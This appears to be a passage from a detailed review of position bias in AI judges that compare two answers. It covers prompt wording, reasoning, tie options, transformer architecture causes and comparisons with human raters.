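| Llama 2 7B | 26% | 54% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 26% |

The few extra words made little difference for three of the models, but they changed Llama 2 7B's strong lean toward the second slot into a slight lean toward the first.

The quality the question asked about could matter even more. When FlanT5 3B compared the same short texts written from a set of facts, it chose the first slot 46 percent of the time if asked which was more fluent, but 89 percent of the time if asked which matched the meaning of the facts. The model was poor at judging meaning, so it probably saw little difference in quality, which left position more influence over its choice. A smaller perceived difference alone can't explain why the lean also changed direction, from the second slot to the first.

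A broader test of newer judges comes from the R package pairwiseLLM, which compares pieces of writing. Its *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* took 20 short passages at graded levels of quality and ran all 190 pairs in both orders through five prompt templates. The judges were 11 models, four of them tested with reasoning both on and off, for 15 configurations. They had to name a winner and return nothing else. Averaged over the 15 configurations, the templates performed as follows.

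| Main instruction in the template | Position consistency | Share for the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for each sample, then decide | 89% | 48% |
| Mentally shuffle the samples | 89% | 47% |
| Assess each sample separately, then compare | 89% | 46% |
| Choose the better sample (brief instructions) | 89% | 46% |
| Look for the faults in each sample | 87% | 47% |

The judge affected consistency more than the template did. Averaged over the five templates, consistency ranged from 81 percent for Qwen3 235B to 92 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning. But many of the pairs were easy to judge because they compared a three-sentence passage of simple statements with a polished paragraph. Pairs closer in quality might have shown larger differences between the templates.

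The template also had large effects on individual judges that the averages don't show. Kimi K2 kept its winner on 94 percent of pairs with the brief template but on only 80 percent when it had to look for faults. DeepSeek-V3 chose the first slot 56 percent of the time with the shuffling template and 45 percent with separate assessments. The brief template was the best of the five for Kimi K2 and the worst for Qwen3. With 190 pairs, a difference of up to about six points between two templates could be due to chance, but Kimi K2's 14-point drop is much larger.

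Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always flipped toward the second summary when Zhang and colleagues asked it for a single letter. In the pairwiseLLM tests with reasoning off, Haiku also returned only its choice, yet it was consistent on 90 percent of pairs and chose the first slot 47 percent of the time. Asking for only a verdict therefore isn't enough to produce the extreme lean toward the second slot. Other differences between the tests, including the texts, the criterion and the option of a tie, may explain it.

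Other tests of wording measure order effects less directly. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried several prompts on Qwen3 4B and found no material change in its consistency. CIP's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that in one case, changing only the template substantially reshuffled a model's ranking of haiku. That test measured the final ranking, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from position.

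### Telling the judge to ignore the order

Guides to building judges often recommend warning the judge about order effects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, advises developers to tell the judge that the order of the responses should not influence its evaluation. An experimenter could test whether this works by running the same template with and without the warning, changing nothing else.

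The pairwiseLLM tests can't provide that comparison because all five templates contain a warning, but they suggest that a more elaborate warning adds little. One template tells the judge to ignore the order, mentally shuffle the samples and ask whether Sample 1 would still be better if it came second. The brief template says only that the order is random and that position should not count. Average consistency was 89 percent for both.

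The template for arguments on both sides showed no sign of pushing judges too far toward the second sample, even though its warning was one-sided. It includes the instruction "Do not default to the first sample read" but no matching warning about the second. Its average share for the first slot was the highest of the five templates and the closest to one half.

Warning the judge about position bias doesn't remove it. Qwen3 235B chose the second slot about 59 percent of the time on average, even though every template included a warning. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, told GPT-4o to avoid position biases when ranking several answers at once, but it still tended to favor the earlier answers in every version of the task. A warning is easy to include, but it doesn't replace running the comparison in both orders.

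### Reasoning before the verdict

The same guide also recommends having the judge write a detailed rationale before its verdict, so that it relies less on superficial cues such as position. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing judges prompted to give a brief explanation first with judges prompted to give only a verdict. They recorded the probability the model gave to each possible verdict, not just the winner, and measured how much the result changed when the answers were swapped.

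They report both the average movement and the average squared movement, which gives large movements more weight. If the probability that an answer wins moves from 0 to 1 on one pair in ten and doesn't change on the rest, both averages are 0.1. If it moves by 0.1 on every pair, the average movement is still 0.1 but the average squared movement is 0.01. The table gives the results when the judge had to choose one of the two answers.

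| Judge and benchmark | Movement, with reasoning | Movement, without | Squared movement, with reasoning | Squared movement, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 0.357 | 0.329 | 0.193 | 0.154 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 0.312 | 0.355 | 0.174 | 0.172 |

With reasoning, GPT-4o's two figures are almost equal, so nearly all the movement came from complete reversals. Without reasoning, complete reversals were rarer on RewardBench, but smaller shifts made up the difference, so the average movement between orders was the same. Flips may not have become rarer, since a shift from 0.55 to 0.45 also changes the winner.

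Wang and colleagues attribute this to sharpening, meaning that once a judge has written an argument for one answer, it gives almost all the probability to the matching verdict. But they generated only one explanation per prompt, so the probability they measured depends on that particular text. If the judge had written 50 explanations, some might have supported the other answer, and the average probability could have been much less extreme. Part of the apparent harm may therefore come from measuring the judge's uncertainty after a single explanation, which hides it.

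Leaving out the explanation also makes weaker judges less accurate. With both orders averaged, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74 to 69 percent without it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 89 to 91 percent on RewardBench but fell from 87 to 86 percent on MT-Bench.

Reasoning models give mixed results. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3 4B on 1,000 RewardBench samples with reasoning mode off and on. The table shows their result alongside the averages over the five pairwiseLLM templates.

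| Judge | Position consistency, reasoning off | Position consistency, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 88% | 84% |

Qwen's gain varied widely by task. On ordinary chat questions, its consistency was 95 percent in both modes. On RewardBench's reasoning tasks, consistency rose from 76 to 96 percent and accuracy from 77 to 96 percent. Most likely, reasoning helped the model work out which answer was right. That widens the quality gap *s* and makes position less likely to decide the verdict, even if the order term *b* stays the same.

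Some of Qwen's flips may also have been noise, since the model ran at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7. When Jayarao and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence about one of the assistants, consistency was 89 percent without reasoning and 94 percent with it. The model was sensitive to changes in general, and reasoning made it more consistent both when the answers were swapped and when the irrelevant sentence was added.

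The three Claude models improved slightly with reasoning turned on, even though the testers also raised the temperature from 0 to 1. GPT-5.1 became less consistent with four of the five templates and stayed the same with the fifth. Extra randomness could produce more flips, but it would not explain why the share of GPT-5.1's choices that went to the first slot also moved further from one half, from 44.5 to 42.1 percent.

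In tests on the blog of the search-marketing company DEJAN, a newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, compared web pages it had written itself and favored the first page less when it reasoned. When the pages described different businesses, it chose the first 92 percent of the time with reasoning off and 75 percent with it on. When the pages differed by a single edit, the figures were 69 and 67 percent. This is weak evidence about judging answers, but it is another case where the benefit of reasoning depended on the material. Feng and colleagues also found only a minor improvement when they raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, from low to high. Their measure also counts random changes, so part of the improvement may come from a drop in those.

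*Tampered ML* (2026) shows more clearly how order can affect a judge that reasons. The judges chose between original machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw. They often picked the original in one order but not the other, and the order in which they picked it was usually the same. A judge that simply followed position could be right in one order without finding the flaw.

The experimenters gave Claude Opus 4.7 a description of each flaw and had it read the judges' rationales from cases where they had chosen correctly in only one order. Among the more capable judges, over 86 percent of these rationales identified the flaw. The figure was 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, although it had one of the most visible position biases. A judge can't name a hidden flaw without having found it, even if it wrote the rationale to justify a choice it had already made. In these cases, then,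 order seems to have done more than break a tie. It seems to have affected what the judge noticed or how much weight it gave the flaw. Order also often changed the judges' stated confidence and the length of their reasoning, even when they chose correctly in both orders.

### Ties and scores

Wang and colleagues found that adding a tie option barely changed GPT-4o's sensitivity to answer order but nearly doubled Llama 3.1 8B's. With written reasoning on RewardBench, the average change in judgment between orders went from 0.086 to 0.085 for GPT-4o and from 0.36 to 0.68 for Llama. A change from a tie to a clear winner counts as only 0.5, so Llama must often have switched from favoring one answer to favoring the other.

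The extra option didn't improve accuracy much either. With reasoning and both orders averaged, GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench stayed at about 89 percent, while Llama's fell from 74 to 73 percent. A five-point scale, which added "much better" in each direction, lowered Llama's accuracy to 70 percent.

Asking the judge to score both answers in the same prompt helped Llama more. On RewardBench with reasoning, its average movement fell from 0.36 when it chose an answer to 0.20 when it gave scores from 1 to 9. GPT-4o's hardly changed, at 0.086 and 0.090. These figures are only roughly comparable, because one measures a probability of winning and the other a difference between scores. In each judge's better setup, scoring raised Llama's accuracy from 74 to 77 percent but lowered GPT-4o's from 91 to 88 percent.

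Scoring has its own order effect, because a scoring prompt usually lists what each score means and the judge may favor a certain position in that list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested this by rearranging the five levels of a rubric so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20 percent of the time. Instead, different judges favored different positions, even with the same prompts.

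Averaging over the rearranged rubrics reduces this bias, but it doesn't always bring the scores closer to human ratings. In 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ten judgments with balanced rearrangements agreed with human ratings detectably better than ten with the usual order. The other four were inconclusive.

Judges that return a probability can have a position bias too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compared language models that answer in text with typed decision models, which return a verdict and its probability but no explanation. Every typed model had a position bias, while none of the text-answering judges from 2026 did. The two groups are different models, so the comparison can't show that the output format caused the bias. The result for the text-answering judges also may not hold for other material, since Claude Opus 4.6, released the same year, was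 visibly biased on the tampered research.

Wang and colleagues found that leaving out brief written explanations reduced the squared movement in all 20 combinations of two judges, two benchmarks and five answer formats. This is the most repeatable of these effects, but both judges date from 2024 and the result concerns extreme reversals, not flips in general. The effects of wording, a tie option, scoring and built-in reasoning vary with the judge, sometimes in direction as well as size. A developer who changes any of them has to rerun the swap test on the judge and the kind of answers in use.

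## Why does order matter inside a language model?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes the two answers in a prompt differently depending on which comes first. This happens because the design limits which words can influence which others and includes a signal that marks each word's position.

### How a transformer reads two answers

A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It then updates these lists in a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's numbers, with more weight on the tokens that seem relevant.

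Most language models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, a restriction called the causal mask. Models learn by predicting the next token, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the mask excludes later tokens from the calculation during training because they would reveal the answer.

Suppose a prompt contains a question, two answers and a request for a verdict. The network processes the first answer without information about the second, but it processes the second with the first available. If both answers make the same point, only the representation of the second can reflect the repetition. The verdict comes last and can draw on both answers, but their representations were formed with different information. Swapping the answers changes which one is processed with the other available. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with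 Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) points out that it also changes their tokens' positions, even though the decision is the same.

### Why early text gains influence

The causal mask also gives early text more chances to influence the result. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to indirect influence, in which later tokens absorb information from earlier ones and pass it on.

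A three-token example shows how this works. The first token stands for the first answer, the second for the second answer and the third for the verdict, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, a third of the verdict's information comes from each token, and half of the second answer's information comes from the first answer. In the second layer, the verdict again gets a third of its information from each token, so the first answer's share is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61 percent.

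| Layers | From the first answer | From the second answer | From the verdict token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu and colleagues prove that in a network with only attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text's content. They also trained small networks on data with no position bias, and the deeper networks favored early items more than the shallower ones did.

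Full-size models are less extreme because each layer adds its result to a token's existing numbers instead of replacing them. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes this carry-over in the theory. If half of each token's information carries over at each layer in the three-token example, the first answer's share after three layers is 45 percent and the second's is 25 percent.

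Herasimchyk and colleagues then measured how strongly each input token affected the next-token prediction in ten trained models. On average, the influence predicted by the older theory would have to move by 62 percent of the text's length to match the measurements, compared with 9 percent for their own theory. The measured influence was often U-shaped, with peaks at the start and end of the text.

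Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found that a token's influence follows a U shape across positions even in untrained networks with random weights. In Chowdhury's formula, the peak at the end covers only the last token, which in a judge's prompt is usually part of the instructions. Influence falls steadily over the earlier tokens, so the first of two equally long answers would have more influence than the second. Training changes this somewhat by spreading the peak at the end backward over nearby text.

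### Near and far text

Position encodings usually have the opposite effect, favoring the second answer because it is nearer to where the model produces its verdict. One type, ALiBi, lowers the attention between two tokens by an amount that grows with the distance between them. The more common RoPE rotates each token's vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, which also tends to weaken attention over long distances, though much more gradually.

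Wu and colleagues calculated how the mask and an ALiBi-style penalty combine. With a penalty of *m* per token and *t* + 1 layers, influence is greatest at about this many tokens back:

$$x^*=\frac{t}{e^m-1}$$

For 32 layers and a penalty of 0.1, the peak is about 295 tokens before the verdict. That falls in the first answer if each answer is 200 tokens long, but in the second if each is 400. The formula suggests that answer length could reverse a judge's position bias, but Shi and colleagues found only a very weak relation between length and position bias. Their results don't rule the formula out, because the Llama models they tested use RoPE.

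Position can also affect a model through information that the causal mask leaves in the tokens' hidden states. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B look up one entry in a list of 50. In layers 2 to 8, they blocked the target entry's attention to everything before it, as if it came first. Attention to the entry then rose in layers 15 to 20, which they had not changed, so the earlier layers must have passed on information about position.

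Yu and colleagues also found individual numbers in the tokens' lists that rise or fall steadily with position. In Vicuna 7B, amplifying one of these numbers shifted attention toward the start of the text, and reversing its sign shifted attention toward the end. Scaling one such number raised Gemma 1.1 7B's accuracy on a longer lookup task from 82 to 98 percent, but a similar change lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 71 to 54 percent. They did not test pairwise judging.

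### Making the calculation symmetric

In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute position bias to the causal mask and the position encoding, because the other operations in a transformer treat a token the same way wherever it appears. Their method, PINE, changes both parts without retraining the model. They tested it on language models used as judges.

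PINE first lets the tokens in each answer attend to the other answer. Within an answer, tokens still attend only to earlier ones, so the word order keeps its meaning. PINE then replaces the answers' positions in the prompt. While the network processes an answer, PINE treats that answer as the last and puts the other before it. When the network produces the verdict, PINE measures how much attention each answer would get without position encoding and puts the one with more attention closer to the verdict. None of these steps depends on the original order, so swapping the answers can't change the verdict.

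Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench. The table shows how often six judges picked the better answer on the benchmark's reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and code.

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
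| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

PINE scored 6 to 10 points higher than the shuffled order for five of the six judges. Shuffling mixes the two orders at random, so the shuffled score should be about halfway between the scores for the two orders, but four of these five judges scored lower with shuffling than in either fixed order. The runs, or the way the researchers scored them, probably differed in some other respect. Compared with the midpoint of the two fixed orders, PINE raised the score by about 3.5 points for Llama 3 70B and by less than one point for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 32B, but lowered it by nearly 7 points for Qwen 1.5 72B.

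On the full benchmark, which adds chat and safety questions, five of these judges gained only one or two points over the shuffled order, and Qwen 1.5 72B lost one. Some judges also followed instructions less well with PINE, for example by answering the user's question instead of comparing the answers. PINE guarantees the same verdict in both orders, but not necessarily a better one.

PINE took about twice as long as ordinary judging, so it takes roughly as long as running the judge in both orders. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so it can't be used with judges that a company offers only as an online service.

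A simpler way to treat the answers equally is to give them the same positions and block attention between them. Llama 3 8B scored 56.5 percent on the reasoning questions this way, compared with 73.4 percent with PINE. The judge seems to need information passed between the answers, even though the causal mask normally allows this in only one direction. Removing all position information would be worse still. *Set-LLM* (2025) explains that a model with no causal mask and no position encoding would ignore the order of all the words, including those within each answer.

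### What training may add

Training can also teach a model to favor one position. Suppose a developer trains a judge on labeled pairs and the better answer comes first in a share *q* of them. A judge that learns this pattern accurately will add the following order term to its verdicts:

$$b=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the better answer comes first in 60 percent of the pairs, *b* is about 0.4, and the judge will pick the first of two equal answers 60 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 leans toward the second summary. For unbalanced labels to produce a lean that strong, the better answer would have to come second in more than 90 percent of the pairs. People would probably notice an imbalance that large, so unbalanced labels are probably not the whole explanation.

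Wu and colleagues showed directly that biased training data can make a network favor one position, but only in very small networks that looked up a label in a list of eight items. When the training examples always put the relevant item in the same place, whether first, middle or last, networks with position encodings learned to favor that place. Networks with the causal mask and no position encodings could learn to favor the start but not the middle or end.

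The task also affects which positions a model favors. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained GPT-2 models and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to begin with the first items, while models that had to recall only the last few favored the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks did worst on items in the middle. T5, which reads its input without a causal mask, did not favor the start when it had to recall the whole list. In these experiments, favoring the start depended on both the task and the causal mask.

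The evidence about full-size judges is much less direct. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied how hints, such as a suggested answer, change a model's choice. It found that the attention units that respond to hints already exist before a developer trains the model to be a helpful assistant. That later training may adjust a model's response to order in a similar way, but the experiments tested only hints. *Utility Engineering* suggests that models learn to pick a fixed position when they are indifferent, and Labruna and colleagues suggest that models learn from online debates to expect the stronger argument second. Neither paper tests its idea on training data, and outsiders can't do so for commercial judges because the developers don't publish the data.

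### Similar models with opposite leans

The architecture explains why order can affect a verdict, but it doesn't determine which answer benefits. On the full RewardBench dataset, Qwen 1.5 4B was right 77 percent of the time when the better answer came second and only 30 percent when it came first. Qwen 1.5 110B did better when the better answer came first, at 87 percent compared with 76 percent when it came second. Larger models usually have more layers, so this difference fits the theory that depth favors early text, but models of different sizes also differ in what they learn.

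A single model's order bias can reverse from one set of questions to another. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, Llama 3 8B was more accurate when the better answer came second (49 percent, against 35 percent when it came first). On the reasoning questions, it was more accurate when the better answer came first. Depth can't explain this reversal because the network was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the model responded to the texts or the task. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), 30 models chose between short-term and long-term options, and their order bias also changed with the time horizon in the question.

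Reasoning can also overcome an architectural tendency. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models reasoned at length before answering, the position of the relevant information in the text made almost no difference to their performance, although the causal mask was still there. But finding information is a different task from choosing between two answers, and some judges keep a strong position bias even when they reason.

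The theories also predict how much an answer influences the judge, which is different from how favorably the judge rates it. If the first answer has more influence, its strengths may count for more when both answers are good, and its faults when both are poor. The judge would then favor the first of two good answers and the second of two poor ones, as Yin and colleagues found with colors and résumés. A fixed architecture could therefore produce a position preference that depends on quality, but nobody has tested this by measuring influence and verdicts on the same pairs.

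The U-shaped pattern resembles human memory, since people also recall the beginning and end of a list best. But people's impressions of the first answer can fade while they read the second, whereas a transformer keeps both answers available until the verdict. The closest parallel is the direction of comparison, because people often judge the second option against the first, and a transformer processes the second answer with the first already available. Rewording the question can reverse this direction for people but doesn't change a transformer's causal mask. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may put important information at the beginning and end of what they write because readers pay most attention there, and that models trained on that writing may learn the same pattern. They have shown that small networks can learn such a pattern from artificial data, but not that large models learned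 it from human writing.

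## Are people or models swayed more by the order of AI answers?

Few studies have measured order effects in people who compare AI answers, and even fewer also had a model judge the same material. The two closest comparisons used models that developers have since replaced. In one, people were less biased than nearly all the models. In the other, people and GPT-4 were about equally consistent.

### People and models on the same material

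Koo and colleagues ran their human study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They chose 25 questions, drew 15 pairs of model answers for each, and added a reversed copy of every pair, for a total of 750 pairs. They divided 75 workers into groups of three and gave each group the 30 pairs for one question, so every worker saw the same answers in both orders.

The score was the share of a worker's 15 original pairs on which the worker picked the same slot in both orders. People averaged 0.20, while Vicuna 13B, the model Koo and colleagues compared them with, scored 0.32, and random choice would score about 0.25. These scores count only the slot that each judge favored more often. Vicuna also picked the last slot twice on 17 percent of pairs, so its chosen answer changed with the order on 49 percent of pairs, about as often as random choice would. For people,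 the share for the other slot can be at most 0.20, so their chosen answer changed on between 20 and 40 percent of pairs.

Fifteen of the 16 models in the study scored above 0.20 on this measure. The exception was GPT-4, which scored 0.17 and had a flip rate of 23 percent. The workers were therefore less biased than nearly all the models of the time, though not clearly less than GPT-4.

The human test could have overstated or understated the effect of order. The workers never judged an unchanged pair twice, so some of their flips may have come from inattention or a change of mind. But they saw both copies of a pair within a batch of 30, all on one question, so anyone who recognized a pair could have repeated the earlier choice, which would make people look steadier than they are. The models could not do this because each prompt was separate.

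*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) found no gap between people and GPT-4 in how much answer order affected their verdicts. Speakers of ten Indian languages compared answers to questions about health, finance and local culture. Three people judged each pair, with the majority deciding, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs under similar instructions. About a tenth of the pairs were shown again with the answers reversed. On average, both people and GPT-4 gave the same verdict as before on more than 90 percent of these repeats.

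Neither the people nor GPT-4 particularly favored option A or option B over the whole set. This is stronger evidence against position bias than it would be in most datasets, because Watts and colleagues put each model's answers in the two positions equally often, so stronger answers in one position could not have hidden a preference for the other.

The same people probably judged both copies of each repeated pair, and may have remembered their first verdict, though Watts and colleagues don't specify this. Any two raters gave the same verdict about 70 percent of the time. Ignoring ties, this is the agreement to expect if each rater gives the more popular verdict with probability 0.82. Two separate panels of three would then reach the same majority on about 84 percent of pairs even if order had no effect, and on fewer if some pairs were harder than others. Separate panels are therefore unlikely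 to have been consistent on more than 90 percent, unless the repeated pairs were unusually easy.

People also declared more ties than GPT-4 did. When both answers contained made-up information, people named a winner in 53 percent of comparisons and GPT-4 in 87 percent. A rater who declares a tie in both orders counts as consistent without having to choose between two close answers. GPT-4 reached similar consistency while choosing more often, so its score may understate how little the order affected its choices.

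### Datasets that show each pair in one order

Larger human datasets usually show each pair in only one order, so they can reveal an overall preference for the first or second position but not whether reversing the order would change a verdict. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected verdicts from paid raters, usually at least three for each pair. The raters first scored each response on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then said which was better and by how much. They could not call a tie between two acceptable responses.

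After combining the verdicts on each pair, the researchers found that raters preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. In the rest, the verdicts averaged out to no preference. Among the tasks with a preference, raters favored the second response in 53.3 percent. There were more than 7,000 such tasks, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

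Order may not explain why raters preferred the second response more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may have favored the response they read last, but also that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The second response also received the higher helpfulness score more often, in 39.3 percent of tasks compared with 33.9 percent for the first. These scores don't settle the question, because raters could see both responses while scoring, so order could have affected the scores too.

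Raters slightly preferred the second response in 18.5 percent of tasks and the first in 14.8 percent, which accounts for most of the second response's overall lead. Clearer preferences were split almost evenly, with 23.1 percent for the second response and 21.7 percent for the first. If the lead arose only because stronger models appeared second more often, the second response should also have won more of the clear preferences. The pattern fits an order effect on close pairs somewhat better, but only randomly assigning responses to positions could have confirmed it.

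Wang and colleagues call this lean small compared with the 25 to 75 percent position bias they cite for GPT-4 and Claude from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4 and Claude, because the earlier study tested them on deliberately similar answers. That study also found that GPT-4's position bias could almost disappear when it compared two models that differed a lot in performance. Much of the contrast may therefore come from the pairs of answers rather than from whether people or models judged them.

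A newer dataset has a lean of almost the same size. For *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired and trained people to compare how models would respond as a character in a social situation, such as an awkward reunion between two former colleagues. Of 17,676 votes, 43.6 percent went to option B and 39.2 percent to option A. In the rest, people judged both good or both poor. Option B won 52.7 percent of the votes that went to a single option. This figure has the same weakness as the one from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, unless each model appeared equally often as option A and option B.

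*PerSo* (2026) tests social intelligence by having models and people choose between two persuaders. It shows how an uneven split of correct answers between the two positions can badly confuse a comparison of people with models. The order was random for the models, and 12 of the 15 picked the first persuader between 45 and 58 percent of the time. The other three favored the second, picking it 60 to 65.5 percent of the time. But in the examples shown to people, the correct answer was usually second, so a person who judged every example correctly would have seemed to favor the second position.

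### Votes in public arenas

Public chatbot arenas, where visitors ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better reply, have collected far more human judgments than any of these studies. If an arena assigns models to the two sides at random, the share of wins on each side directly measures its voters' average bias toward one side.

Published analyses of human votes don't necessarily estimate how much answer order sways voters. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Their formula for the human votes includes the two models' scores and how closely related the models are, but has no term for order. They did include a term for position when they analyzed language models' choices in a separate experiment.

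*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) does not show whether answer order sways people, because the researchers randomly relabeled the answers A and B after people voted. The paper combined 27,734 pairs that people had already judged, some from the same arena. It reports that people preferred response B almost exactly 50 percent of the time, while all three model judges favored it significantly more often. Because of the relabeling, the human figure would have been near 50 percent even if every voter had always picked the first answer on the screen.

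Arena voters also differ from paid raters in ways that could strengthen an order effect. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's arena, notes that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting. In *Copilot Arena* (2025), programmers see two code completions, one above the other. They press Tab to accept the top one and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. A preference for the top completion could come from reading it first or from the easier keystroke. The designers randomize the order so that neither favors a particular model.

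### Two people are not a swap test

An arena voter normally sees a pair only once, so comparing the two orders usually means comparing different voters, which mixes the effect of order with ordinary disagreement. The raters in *PARIKSHA* agreed with each other 70 percent of the time, so two such raters would give different verdicts on about 30 percent of pairs even if order had no effect. A model judge avoids most of this problem because the same model can judge both orders.

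Randomly assigning the order to many people spreads different tastes evenly across the two orders, so the difference in votes measures the average effect of order. If an answer wins 55 percent of votes when it comes first and 45 percent when it comes second, that effect is ten percentage points. This method can't show how many individuals the order affected, because people who lean toward whichever answer comes first cancel out people who lean toward the second.

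Asking the same person to judge a pair in both orders does show whether their verdict flips, but they may remember their first verdict. A longer delay would make that less likely, but would also give them more time to change their mind for other reasons. Repeating some pairs in the same order after the same delay would show how often people change their minds for reasons other than order.

### Leans that cancel and leans that repeat

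For a ranking, the average size of the bias may matter less than whether the judges all favor the same slot. If a researcher compares two equally good systems and always lists the same one first, that system should win half the verdicts. It would do so with ten human judges if five picked the first slot 60 percent of the time and the other five picked it 40 percent of the time, because their biases would cancel out. A single model judge that picks the first slot 60 percent of the time would give that system 60 percent of the wins, whether it judged 100 pairs or 10,000.

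More generally, let the net leans of individual raters vary around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. If *k* raters drawn at random judge equal numbers of pairs, their combined lean has

$$\text{mean}=\mu,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

When σ is 0.10, the combined lean of 25 raters is typically within about 0.02 of the average, while a single rater's lean is typically within 0.10. A model judge counts as one rater, no matter how many verdicts it gives.

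The average μ doesn't shrink as the number of raters grows. If order caused the whole lean in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, μ was about −0.03 among the tasks with a preference. Taking a majority vote can even increase a shared lean. If three raters each pick the first of two equal answers 55 percent of the time, their majority picks it 57.5 percent of the time. Even when raters' opposite leans cancel in the totals, the verdict on a particular pair may still depend on which rater judged it.

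*The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives an example of model judges tending to favor one answer slot. Each judge compared 500 candidate answers with a fixed reference answer in both orders, and the researchers recorded each verdict as a margin in favor of slot A. The average margin over both orders was −0.33 for both DeepSeek and Qwen, favoring slot B, and +0.89 for Nemotron, an Nvidia model, favoring slot A. All three saw identical inputs.

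The judges then compared answers in tournaments of four, where the first-listed answer was always in slot A and the last-listed answer was always in slot B. If order had no effect, the answer in each list position should win about 25 percent of the time. DeepSeek picked the last-listed answer 44.6 percent of the time, and Nemotron picked the first-listed answer 67.5 percent of the time. A group of people who leaned toward different slots would have distorted the results much less, although a lean they all shared would still have affected them.

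Given two copies of the same answer, DeepSeek declared a tie 95.8 percent of the time, so a test on identical answers would have shown almost none of its lean. Nemotron declared a tie only 42.3 percent of the time and otherwise tended to favor slot A.

A model judge's position bias can vary with what it is judging, though. In the data that Żatuchin reanalyzed, Llama 3.1 70B compared human-written product descriptions with model-written ones. It decided by position on 72 percent of items when the model-written description was its own, and on 26 percent when another model had written it. It preferred its own description to the human one 83 percent of the time among the items it judged consistently, but only 63 percent of the time overall. One judge's errors can therefore be concentrated in a single comparison and look like a difference in quality or taste.

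### Have current judges caught up?

Two recent model judges show about as much position bias as the people in the human datasets. The table gives the share of verdicts that favored the answer shown second, excluding verdicts that named no winner. The three models judged the pairs that Wedgwood and colleagues had put in random order.

| Judge | Share for the second slot |
|---|---|
| People, *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 53.3% |
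| People, *Social Arena* | 52.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored one position much more strongly than the people did. The human figures may partly reflect differences in answer quality between the two positions, so the raters' actual position bias could be smaller or larger than it appears.

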